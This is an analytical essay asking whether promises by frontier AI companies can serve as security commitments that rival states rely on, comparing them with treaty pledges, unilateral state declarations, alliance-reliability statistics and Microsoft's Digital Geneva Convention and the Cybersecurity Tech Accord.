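# Can Private Companies Make Security Commitments That States Can Rely On?

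## What a state pledge does in arms control and what a company can promise

A security commitment is a promise to protect another party or not to endanger it. States make these promises to one another in arms control, and private companies now make them in artificial intelligence (AI), often at the invitation of governments. Nobody has settled whether another state can safely act on the companies' promises.

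Suppose a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, promises not to build or release any model above a stated level of danger. A rival of the country where the company is based runs its own AI programme, partly out of fear of what the company may produce. The rival government must decide whether to hold that programme back because of the promise. If it holds back, both countries avoid a race as long as the company keeps its word, but if the company breaks its word, the rival has lost years that it may never recover.

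To rely on a promise is to act on it in a way that leaves one worse off if the promisor breaks it, for example by giving up a weapon or a programme. A government that merely welcomes a company's announcement has not relied on it. The announcement is a company commitment, meaning a promise by a private company, in any form, about its own future conduct. Arms control would instead use a state pledge, which is a promise by a state about its conduct, whether in a treaty, a formal declaration or a political statement. The company's home state is the state where it is based and whose law and orders therefore bind it.

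Foreign governments do not always distinguish a company from its home state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) observe that American companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build such systems. They also cite research finding that Chinese military researchers viewed DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Yet a company and its home state can want different things, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2023. A rival state assessing a company's promise therefore has to judge both the company and its home state, which has promised nothing.

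### What the other side gets from a state pledge

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, defines arms control as the agreements states make to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example because much of the activity it governs takes place inside private firms. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Under Article I, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *CWC Text Excerpts*).

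In arms control, the state makes the promise, and the state continues when its government changes. Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, an online edition of the treaty that governs other treaties, sets out the general rules. Article 26 makes every treaty in force binding on its parties, and Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law as an excuse for not performing. A president who dislikes a predecessor's treaty can withdraw from it by the agreed procedure, but cannot claim that it bound only the predecessor.

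A state also answers for people outside its government. Each member of the Convention must pass laws, including criminal laws, that forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do what the state itself has promised not to do. These laws are needed because the Convention does not take effect inside a country by itself, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees it, explained in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998). A neighbour that relies on the Convention can therefore take its complaints to the state and does not have to assess every chemical manufacturer across the border.

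Verification lets outsiders find out whether a promisor is keeping its promise. According to the OPCW's *Article I* page, members must file declarations within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for them. Plants that make listed chemicals must also report to their own government and admit OPCW inspectors, according to *Information About the Convention*, published by India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC. Lamberth and Scharre quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the central difficulty with inspection, which is that the transparency that reassures one side may also reveal weaknesses in the other that it could exploit. Some treaties therefore do without inspectors. For example, the parties to the American-Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear missiles relied on their own intelligence services.

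Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the UN Security Council 90 days' notice and explain those events. Ninety days may be too short to rebuild an arsenal, but the other members at least learn of the withdrawal before it takes effect.

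Arms control pledges between states depend on reciprocity. When the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, they declared that it would no longer bind them if others failed to comply. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a certain way as long as named others do the same. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Lamberth and Scharre draw on James Morrow's study of violations of the law of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Lamberth and Scharre argue that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than the world's disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

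Reciprocity works badly when the promise comes from an AI company. If the company breaks its promise, the rival state cannot respond in kind against the company. The rival state can close its market to the company, if the company sells there, or speed up its own AI programme. Speeding up affects the company's home state, which may have promised nothing.

A state pledge is not a guarantee. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that the legal status of an agreement has little effect on whether it succeeds. States broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War, while the informal Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain missiles, has had some success. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both worked for a time and then collapsed. So a company's promise does not fail merely because it is not a treaty, but it has to provide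 by other means what makes successful treaties work.

A pledge also needs to be clear, and the wording of our imaginary promise should worry the rival state. Flat bans have held up better in war than rules with exceptions. Before 1914 states had outlawed poison gas only when a projectile delivered it, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres and technically stay within the rules. A "stated level of danger" invites similar arguments, especially if the company does the measuring. A pledge can also be broken by accident. Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities until August 1940, when German bombers strayed off target and hit central London, and the restraint collapsed within weeks. An AI company could accidentally exceed its own limit because, as Patell and Guest note, dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress.

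### How a promise becomes credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promisor to keep when doing so becomes burdensome. Almost any promise looks reliable before then, so game theorists ask whether keeping it will be rational for the promisor when that time comes.

In his classic *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a $16,000 limit would not convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller can then see that the refusal to go higher is genuine, so the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more. Schelling also noted that the seller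 could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so this kind of commitment lasts only as long as the third party refuses to release the buyer.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, later distinguished two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands, by making a later breach damaging to themselves, or sink costs, by accepting a loss at the outset whatever happens afterwards. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war. Fearon had threats to fight in mind, while Patell and Guest adapt the model to ask how a state could make a promise of restraint believable.

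Let V be what an ill-intentioned promisor would gain by breaking its word, and m the cost it has attached to the promise. If the promisor has tied its hands, it incurs m only if it breaks the promise. Breaking then yields V − m and keeping yields 0, so it keeps its word as long as m is at least as large as V. If m is a sunk cost, the promisor has incurred it either way. Breaking yields V − m and keeping yields −m, so it breaks its word whenever V is above zero. Sunk costs might still reveal something about character, but Patell and Guest doubt even that in their setting, because a promisor with bad intentions has the most to gain from winning trust and would willingly incur them. On this reasoning, an AI company that spends heavily on a safety laboratory gives weaker evidence that it will keep its word than one that agrees to forfeit the same sum if it releases a forbidden model.

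Whoever makes a promise can also remove their own ability to break it. Schelling's example is two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and, since neither trusts the other, make it useless to both. Patell and Guest call the AI equivalent a foreclosure guarantee, in which systems lack the dangerous capability or refuse to use it even when their operator asks. Outsiders would find either claim hard to check. A system that is good at scientific research in general might also help invent a weapon even if its makers had excluded that capability. Short of foreclosure, Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, where the owner could use them remotely and the host could seize them after a breach.

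Some scholars doubt that promisors behave this way. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) examines the main crises of the Cold War and argues that states avoid tying their hands, because a state with no exit can be dragged into the wrong war. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) makes the narrower argument that punishment by a leader's own public for backing down is seldom a factor. If they are right, state pledges are less binding than usually assumed, and the withdrawal clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention is normal for such pledges. A company's promise should then not be held to a standard that state pledges do not meet.

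One remaining difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Signalling models assume that a promisor has a "type", a set of hidden aims that stays fixed throughout, but real promisors change. Officials leave, their successors think differently, and even the same people revise their aims as power comes within reach. The problem seems at least as serious for a company, which can replace its chief executive in an afternoon and change owners within a year.

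The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter a breach today may be too small later. The parties set the penalty, m, when they make the promise, but the gain from a breach, V, can change afterward. A penalty of 5 deters a promisor who stands to gain 3, but not if progress in AI raises the gain to 50. Patell and Guest worry that a state with overwhelming power could disregard penalties that look severe today, and could outgrow the states that were supposed to impose them. Even without such power, a company would have reason to break its promise if the forbidden model would earn far more than the fine.

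### Four forms of company commitment

Companies make four main kinds of commitments, which differ in who can release the company from them and who can penalize it for a breach.

The weakest kind of commitment is a published policy, because the company that writes it can also rewrite it. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models, first issued in September 2023. Breaking such a policy damages a company's reputation with staff, customers and regulators, and that damage can be serious. But Schelling pointed out that nobody can pledge a reputation in secret, because the public must be able to see both the promise and the outcome. The company in our example promises neither to build nor to release a forbidden model. The world will know if it releases one, but perhaps nobody outside will know if it builds one and keeps it in house.

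A joint declaration with governments is harder for a company to revise quietly because the text no longer belongs to the company alone. Officials who sign it also have some stake in the company's good behaviour. CSET treats public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as a way of tying hands, and a joint declaration makes such commitments slightly harder to break. However, it normally gives nobody a right to sue, and the rival state may not have taken part.

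A contract can bind a company in a way that an announcement cannot. Schelling remarks that the legal privileges of corporations include the odd-sounding right to be sued, which is really "the power to make a promise", because nobody would lend to a firm or trade with it without some recourse. AI companies already have contracts with governments. Patell and Guest mention US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Those awards are for capability, but a government could use the same legal means to contract for restraint. The weakness, as with the house buyer's bet, is that the parties can release each other. If a company has contracted with its home state, and that state later decides it wants the dangerous model, the two can strike out the clause without the rival state's consent.

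The strongest form of company commitment is a legal duty, such as a licence requirement for training or releasing models above a certain level. A company accepts such a duty more than it promises it, though it may have asked for the law or helped to draft it. The duty binds whoever runs or owns the company next and can bind competitors too, but a legislature can repeal it. Repealing a law that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires is much harder, because the state would break its pledge to other states. A company cannot join such a treaty, so it needs a state to give its duty this protection.

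### When it makes sense to rely

The rival government still needs a way to decide. Suppose that relying on the promise brings it a gain B if the promise holds and a loss L if the promise fails, both measured against carrying on as before. Let p be the chance that the promise holds. Relying is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L).

If betrayal hurts nine times as much as success helps (B = 1, L = 9), p must exceed 0.9. These numbers and all those that follow are illustrative, since no one has measured B or L for an AI programme.

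A 0.9 chance that the promise holds is a demanding requirement over several years. If the rival state plans to hold back for five years and the chance of a breach is the same each year, a yearly chance of 2% leaves p at 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904, which just passes. A yearly chance of 10% leaves p at 0.59, which is far too low. The table shows how the tolerable risk changes with the stakes.

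| Loss if the promise fails (gain if it holds = 1) | Chance of holding must exceed | Yearly chance of breach tolerable over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | about 13% |
| 4 | 0.80 | about 4.4% |
| 9 | 0.90 | about 2.1% |
| 99 | 0.99 | about 0.2% |

Patell and Guest reach the same rule by considering a rival state that must choose between a preventive war, with a loss of c, and trusting a promise, with a loss of V<sub>B</sub> if it is betrayed. The state should refrain from attacking only if the chance that the promisor turns aggressive is at most c/V<sub>B</sub>. If c is 1 and V<sub>B</sub> is 10, the limit is one in ten, as above, because the state gains 1 by avoiding the war if the promise holds and loses 9 more than the war would have taken if it doesn't.

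Assuming a constant yearly risk probably overstates how reliable the company's promise is. If breaking the promise becomes more valuable as the technology improves, the risk of a breach should grow too. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and doubles each year, to 2, 4, 8 and 16%, the promise has about a 72% chance of lasting five years.

The rule can also be used to value the features of a state pledge. Continuity across governments and responsibility for private firms raise p. Verification and notice of withdrawal mostly lower L, because a state that learns of a breach early can restart its programme before it has fallen far behind. If early warning cut the loss from 9 to 4, the rival could accept a yearly risk of about 4.4% instead of 2.1%. Another way to lower L, suggested by Schelling, is to break the bargain into small pieces. If two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red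 Cross if the other does, both will be tempted to cheat. If they give in small alternating instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. A rival state could likewise slow its programme in stages and stop slowing it as soon as the company gave it cause, provided it learned of the cause in time.

Opinion is divided on whether a company's promise can ever meet such a threshold. One view is that only states can give security commitments that other states can rely on. Another is that companies can give them in their own right, as Microsoft and other technology firms tried to do with the proposed Digital Geneva Convention and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a joint pledge on how they would behave in cyberspace. A third is that companies can give them if a state backs their commitments, as states have done, with mixed results, for chemical plants and for private military contractors, the companies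 that sell armed or other military services, usually to states.

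## The view that only states can give security commitments

On this view, companies, however honest, meet none of the three conditions that let another government safely act on a promise, and states meet them all. The promisor needs legal standing toward that government, or a breach will give the government no claim. It needs power over everyone who could break the promise, or others could undo a sincere commitment. It must also have something to lose to that government, or it will have no reason to keep the promise once a breach becomes tempting.

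Many writers on arms control assume, without arguing for it, that only states can give security commitments. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) define arms control for military AI as "diplomatic frameworks" that limit dangerous applications, and they seek agreements among potential adversaries. They want AI researchers to lead much of the technical work. But they also repeat a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies, which lead AI development as governments once led nuclear weapons development, may undervalue national interests.

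Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, argues against relying on company promises alone. Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, begins with an Anthropic job advertisement for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" and a nearly identical position reported at OpenAI. The people in these jobs do much the same work as treaty inspectors. But inspectors work within treaties and answer to governments, while the companies' specialists answer to a chief executive and a board, who can overrule or dismiss them. Without outside oversight, Sofi writes, such arrangements "will not survive the competitive pressures that the companies themselves have identified." Sofi proposes requiring companies to submit their weapons evaluations to an outside body with real authority.

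### Legal standing toward another state

Article 6 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives every state the capacity to conclude treaties. International organisations such as the United Nations can also conclude them, within the powers their members have given them, but companies cannot.

A company can sign a contract with a foreign government, but the contract does not bind the company's home state. The leading decision is the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952). Iran had granted the British company an oil concession in 1933 and passed laws to nationalise the industry in 1951. Britain took the company's case to the Court, which hears disputes between states. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the 1933 agreement was both a contract and a treaty between the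 two governments, partly because the League of Nations had mediated it. The Court disagreed and ruled, by nine votes to five, that it lacked jurisdiction. Britain was not a party to the contract, so Iran could not claim from Britain what it could claim from the company. Levi Carneiro (1952), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro*, thought the contract was nevertheless "of international significance".

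Under the majority's reasoning, a rival state that signed a contract with an AI company would gain rights against the company but not against the company's home state. Those rights could still be useful, since the contract might provide for arbitration and damages. But damages compensate for a lost oil concession much better than for years of lost progress in AI.

A state can bind itself without a treaty, and even without another party to the commitment. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific in most years from 1966 to 1972, and Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop the tests. In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory. France, which did not appear in the case, held two more series of tests, in 1973 and 1974.

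In 1974, French officials began announcing that the atmospheric tests would end. A presidential communiqué in June said only that France would be "in a position" to move underground after that summer's tests. A diplomatic note to New Zealand added that these tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that the summer's round would be the last. In October the defence minister was asked whether he had left out the phrase "in the normal course of events", and he agreed that he had. Australia's Attorney-General had already complained that the June communiqué was not a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking", and in September he found the foreign minister's statement at the United Nations just as inadequate.

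The International Court of Justice (1974) took a different view in its judgment on the case. It held that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it, answers it or gives anything in return. The Court read the French statements as a whole and gave most weight to the president's. It found that France had to expect other governments to notice the announcements and rely on them, and that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider. Since Australia now had what it wanted, the Court decided by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to rule on.

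This outcome also spared the Court a confrontation. *Word Made Law*, a law-journal commentary on the case, raises the possibility that the nuclear powers would have ignored an unfavourable ruling, and France had already tested despite the interim order. France never tested in the atmosphere again, as it had promised, but it resumed underground tests in 1995. New Zealand, which had brought a parallel case, then went back to the Court and lost because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

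The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, later set out ten Guiding Principles on such declarations. Any state can make one, and a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can do so by virtue of the office. A state can rarely use its domestic law to get out of one. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. Colombia later nullified the note under its own law because the minister had lacked the authority to send it, but has not challenged the commitment internationally.

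A state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Under the tenth principle, whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revocation, whether circumstances have changed fundamentally, and how far others have relied on the declaration. A state that gave up a weapon because of the declaration therefore has a stronger claim that revoking it would be arbitrary than a state that only welcomed it.

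The principles also exclude much of what governments say. A declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubt about its scope favours the state that made it. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council gave assurances about nuclear weapons to states that had none. Those states doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission thought the wording justified their doubts. A state's political pledge may therefore give a rival no more legal protection than a company's press release.

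These rules do not cover a company's declaration. A chief executive could repeat the French president's promise almost word for word, in public and to the whole world, without creating any obligation between states. The statement might have consequences at home, for instance if it misled investors, but a foreign government would usually not be a party to that dispute. The company could also revise its policy no matter how much others had relied on it. The home state could be bound if its foreign minister announced that no company in the country would build the forbidden model, but that would be the state's promise rather than the company's.

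### Power over others and something to lose

A state can outlaw what it has promised to prevent, and it can search, arrest and confiscate. A company can discipline its own staff and sue people who break their contracts with it, but it cannot stop a competitor from building the same model, and it may be unable to refuse an order from its home state.

A company's competitors matter because a rival state fears the dangerous model whichever firm builds it. If five companies make the same promise, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five keep it is only about 77%. A sixth company that promised nothing could make the other promises pointless, whereas one law can cover all six and any company founded later. The state may enforce that law badly, but it at least has the means to enforce it.

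The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and has 193 member states, has to work without such a law. According to Sofi, it published a report in March 2026 on how AI affects the treaty. AI tools already help chemists find ways to make a substance faster and with less expertise, and the same tools could make chemical weapons easier to design. The OPCW consults industry and academia about this and urges its members to develop shared norms. But, as Sofi points out, it cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for review, disclose what its own testers found when they tried to misuse the model, or coordinate with the OPCW before releasing a new version.

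Chemical plants admit OPCW inspectors because states agreed that they must, and no state has made a similar agreement for AI models. Sofi notes that California's SB-53 and parts of the EU AI Act require developers to publish their risk frameworks, as New York's RAISE Act will from 2027, but that none of these laws specifically covers evaluations of what a model can contribute to weapons. This gap supports the claim that a company's promise is not enough, but it is also a failure by states, since the OPCW's members could give the organization more authority and have not done so.

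The claim that companies have nothing to lose is the weakest part of the argument, since it is true of only some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so China cannot punish them by closing its market. But a chipmaker or carmaker with factories and customers there could lose a great deal. A government that is already heavily sanctioned and trades little with the country relying on it may have less to lose by breaking a commitment than a multinational company would.

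### How often states keep costly promises

The main reply to this view is that states break their promises too. Arms control treaties are too few and too different to give a useful rate of compliance, but political scientists have counted how often states honour military alliances in war, when keeping the promise is hardest.

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains how researchers count kept and broken alliance promises. They start with a list of wars and look for participants that had allies. They then check whether the war triggered the alliance promise and, if so, whether the ally kept it. An ally that promised to fight keeps its promise by joining on its partner's side, and one that promised neutrality keeps it by staying out or joining its partner.

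Estimates of how often states honour their alliances depend heavily on which promises count. Early studies suggested that allies joined their partners in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and that many do not require anyone to fight. When they counted only what states had actually promised, they found that states had honoured their alliances 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Storm gives a later example of a limited promise. The United States had limited its obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so it broke no promise under that treaty when it did not defend Pakistan against India in 1971.

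Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, took the same approach up to 2003 and found that states kept only 50% of their commitments. The rate was 41% for defence pacts, in which states promise to help an ally under attack. Storm counts 59 tests of these pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards, and the published percentages imply that states kept their promises in about 36 of the earlier tests and only 6 of the later ones.

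In the newest estimate, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) find that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with several members, but trace the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

Relying on a promise is worthwhile when the potential loss is less than p/(1 − p) times the potential gain, where p is the chance that the promise holds. The table applies this rule to the alliance figures.

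| Estimate | Share of promises honoured | Largest loss worth risking (gain = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies | about 25% | 0.3 |
| Leeds and colleagues, 1816–1944 | 74.5% | 2.9 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances, 1816–2003 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts, 1816–2003 | 41% | 0.7 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts after 1945 | 14% | 0.2 |
| Chiba and colleagues, two centuries | about 67% | 2.0 |

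Even the most favourable estimate would not justify reliance where betrayal does nine times as much harm as success does good. But the figures probably make alliances look worse than they are. Alliances that deter attacks are not counted, so the sample may contain too many weak ones. According to Storm, wars tested 53% of the defence pacts in force before 1945 and only 19% of those in force afterwards. The count also omits attacks by non-state groups, such as those of 11 September 2001, which led NATO to invoke its mutual defence clause for the only time.

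Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also apply a strict test of what counts as help. They regard a state as having joined a war only if it lost at least 100 soldiers or sent at least 1,000 troops. On this measure, the United States honoured none of its alliance promises after 1945. Storm identifies five occasions that tested its defence pacts. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States had promised to defend both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys. Most American bilateral pacts only oblige each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and escorting convoys may well have met that obligation.

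These percentages can't be applied directly to promises about AI. An ally has to fight if war comes, whereas a party to an arms control agreement has to refrain from something every day, often unobserved. The studies are more useful for what they suggest about why states break their promises. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds found that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy were strong predictors of broken alliances between 1816 and 1944. Researchers writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, attribute reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege rather than to democracy. A state may therefore remain the same legal person for centuries and still become less likely to keep its promises as its power and institutions change.

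### Breach, withdrawal and expiry

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, from the time it took effect in 1975. It was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the states that keep the official text, yet it ran a vast secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

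This case is a problem for the states-only view. The Soviet Union had legal standing, almost complete power over the people involved and a great deal to lose if the United States reacted. But the same power let it silence anyone who might reveal a breach, and the Convention had no inspectors. The United States had not disarmed in reliance on the Soviet promise, because it had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. A state that had disarmed in reliance on that promise would have been badly exposed.

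The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended with a lawful exit after an alleged breach. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar but permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. Inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied the accusation. In February 2019 the United States gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and it left in August. Later that month it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

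New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not reach an agreement before the treaty expired. President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Unless they agree to one, either country can add warheads without breaking any promise to the other.

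Of the three, only the Soviet case was an admitted breach, and it did the most damage to trust because it came without warning. When the United States left the missile treaty, other governments had six months to prepare, and everyone had known New START's final date since its extension in 2021. Treating all three as broken promises makes states look less reliable than they are. But if the notice is too short for a state that relied on the treaty to catch up, a lawful exit can hurt it almost as much as a breach.

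A company that rewrites its own published policy is closer to withdrawing from a commitment than to breaching one, but without the safeguards that usually accompany withdrawal. It could adopt similar safeguards, for example by promising six months' notice of any change. But it could also delete that promise the day before it wanted to act, and no foreign government would have a legal claim. A state that tried this with a treaty would break the treaty. This legal difference is the strongest part of the states-only view. The poor record of state pledges does not weaken it, but does weaken the assumption that a promisor with legal standing will keep its word, since the Soviet Union had standing and cheated for years.

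Another, more practical objection is that states have not made the promises in question. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein expects political deadlock in Washington to last for years and sees no concrete international agreement either. Goldstein therefore wants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to lead a coalition with common testing and reporting rules, and suggests "a new paradigm of arms control driven by AI companies", but admits that this is a long shot and may be impossible. Even industry leaders look to institutions that states built. Sam Altman of OpenAI has floated "something like an IAEA for advanced AI systems", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states created by treaty. Until states create a counterpart for AI, a government that refuses to rely on companies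 will have no state pledge to rely on instead.

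## The view that companies can: the Digital Geneva Convention and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord

The shortage of state pledges arose in cybersecurity before it arose in AI. During the 2010s, governments increasingly broke into computer systems abroad but could not agree on binding rules against it. Technology companies responded by asking states for a treaty and making promises of their own. They signed those promises in 2018, so their record is now long enough to judge.

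### Why companies might be better placed than states

The case for companies starts with who owns the things that need protecting. In his February 2017 keynote (*Transcript of Keynote Address at the RSA Conference 2017*), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed out that undersea cables, data centres, servers, laptops and phones are private property. When a government attacks them, company engineers usually respond before any other government does. The states-only view stresses that a state can outlaw what it has promised to prevent. A software company doesn't need that power over its own products, because it writes and updates them.

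Companies can also make some promises that states cannot. *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft paper on rules of conduct in cyberspace, lists proposed duties for states and for companies. Avoiding mass disruption through offensive operations is only on the states' list, because only states can cause it, while sending security patches to every user is only on the companies' list. A global supplier can send those patches even when its users' governments are in conflict with each other.

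Speed is another advantage. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a law-journal commentary, judged a company pledge more likely to succeed than a treaty because the private sector can set standards for itself faster than states can. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report* (2026) gives a recent example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system. More than 40 companies joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing to repair critical systems before attackers could obtain similar tools. Meanwhile, members of the UN's new permanent body on cybersecurity, which decides by consensus, were still debating its procedures. However, companies can usually drop standards they adopted this quickly just as easily.

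The commercial argument is that a company selling to every country loses customers everywhere if it takes sides. Charney and colleagues reason that a supplier cannot help one customer attack another and still succeed in a world market. *Privatized Cybersecurity Law* (Kilovaty, 2020) quotes a similar suggestion by the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, that neutrality may be the best way for these companies to grow.

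The threat of losing customers constrains a company only if the customers would find out. If the chance of exposure is q and the penalty, here the lost business, is m, the expected penalty is qm. The company then has a commercial reason to keep its word only if qm is at least as large as V, its gain from secretly helping a government. If the help is worth 5 and exposure would cost 50, the chance of exposure must be at least 10%, and intelligence agencies work hard to keep it lower. Kilovaty also notes that a company has a stronger wish to stay out of cyber conflict when taking part brings in no revenue and regulators do not compel it. A government can change the first condition by paying and the second by issuing an order.

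### From norms to a proposed convention

Microsoft began with norms, which are shared expectations about proper behaviour and need not be law. In December 2014 Microsoft's *Cybersecurity Norms* (2014) distinguished norms for improving defences from norms for limiting conflict. Microsoft proposed six norms for states that year, and people began to ask whether it would accept any itself. Charney and colleagues answered in June 2016 with six norms for the industry. Global companies would:

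- refuse to let states weaken the security of mass-market products
- follow agreed practices for disclosing software flaws
- work together against attacks by states
- refuse to trade in flaws for offensive use
- help governments to respond to incidents
- patch all users, whoever was attacking them

Charney and colleagues argued that the two sets of norms would reinforce each other. If states promise not to put backdoors (hidden means of access) into products, and companies promise not to allow them, a breach requires "malfeasance by two separate actors". If there is a 10% chance that a government tries to insert a backdoor and a 10% chance that the company agrees, the chance of a backdoor is 1%. But if the government can force the company to comply, the second figure rises to 100%, and the company's promise adds no protection.

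In their 2016 paper, Charney and colleagues cautioned that the industry norms might not apply to companies that work for a single government and may even help to build cyber weapons. They also saw great risk in rushing to make new laws for cyberspace, and wanted states and companies to gain experience with norms first.

Eight months later Smith called for a new law in a speech at the RSA Conference, a large security-industry event in San Francisco. He argued that the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in war, but governments were now attacking civilians in peacetime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), a blog post on the same theme, cites North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony in retaliation for a film. Smith saw some grounds for hope in the September 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to conduct or support the theft of intellectual property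 by hacking, and in the G20's endorsement of the principle two months later.

Microsoft's policy paper *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* lists ten clauses that the company wanted states to make legally binding. States would not attack systems on which public safety or the world economy depends. They would not hack journalists or citizens involved in elections, steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or require backdoors in mass-market products. They would adopt a clear policy that strongly favoured reporting software flaws to the makers. They could still develop cyber weapons, but only limited, precise ones that nobody could reuse. States would have to keep these weapons secure, stop them from spreading and avoid mass damage to civilian infrastructure. They would also help companies recover from attacks.

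Microsoft also wanted an independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Its experts would come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Charney and colleagues had explained that victims could not be left to do this themselves, because a government may stay silent to protect its intelligence methods and a company may do so when the attacking state is a customer. Worldwide sales therefore discourage a company from reporting attacks as well as from joining them.

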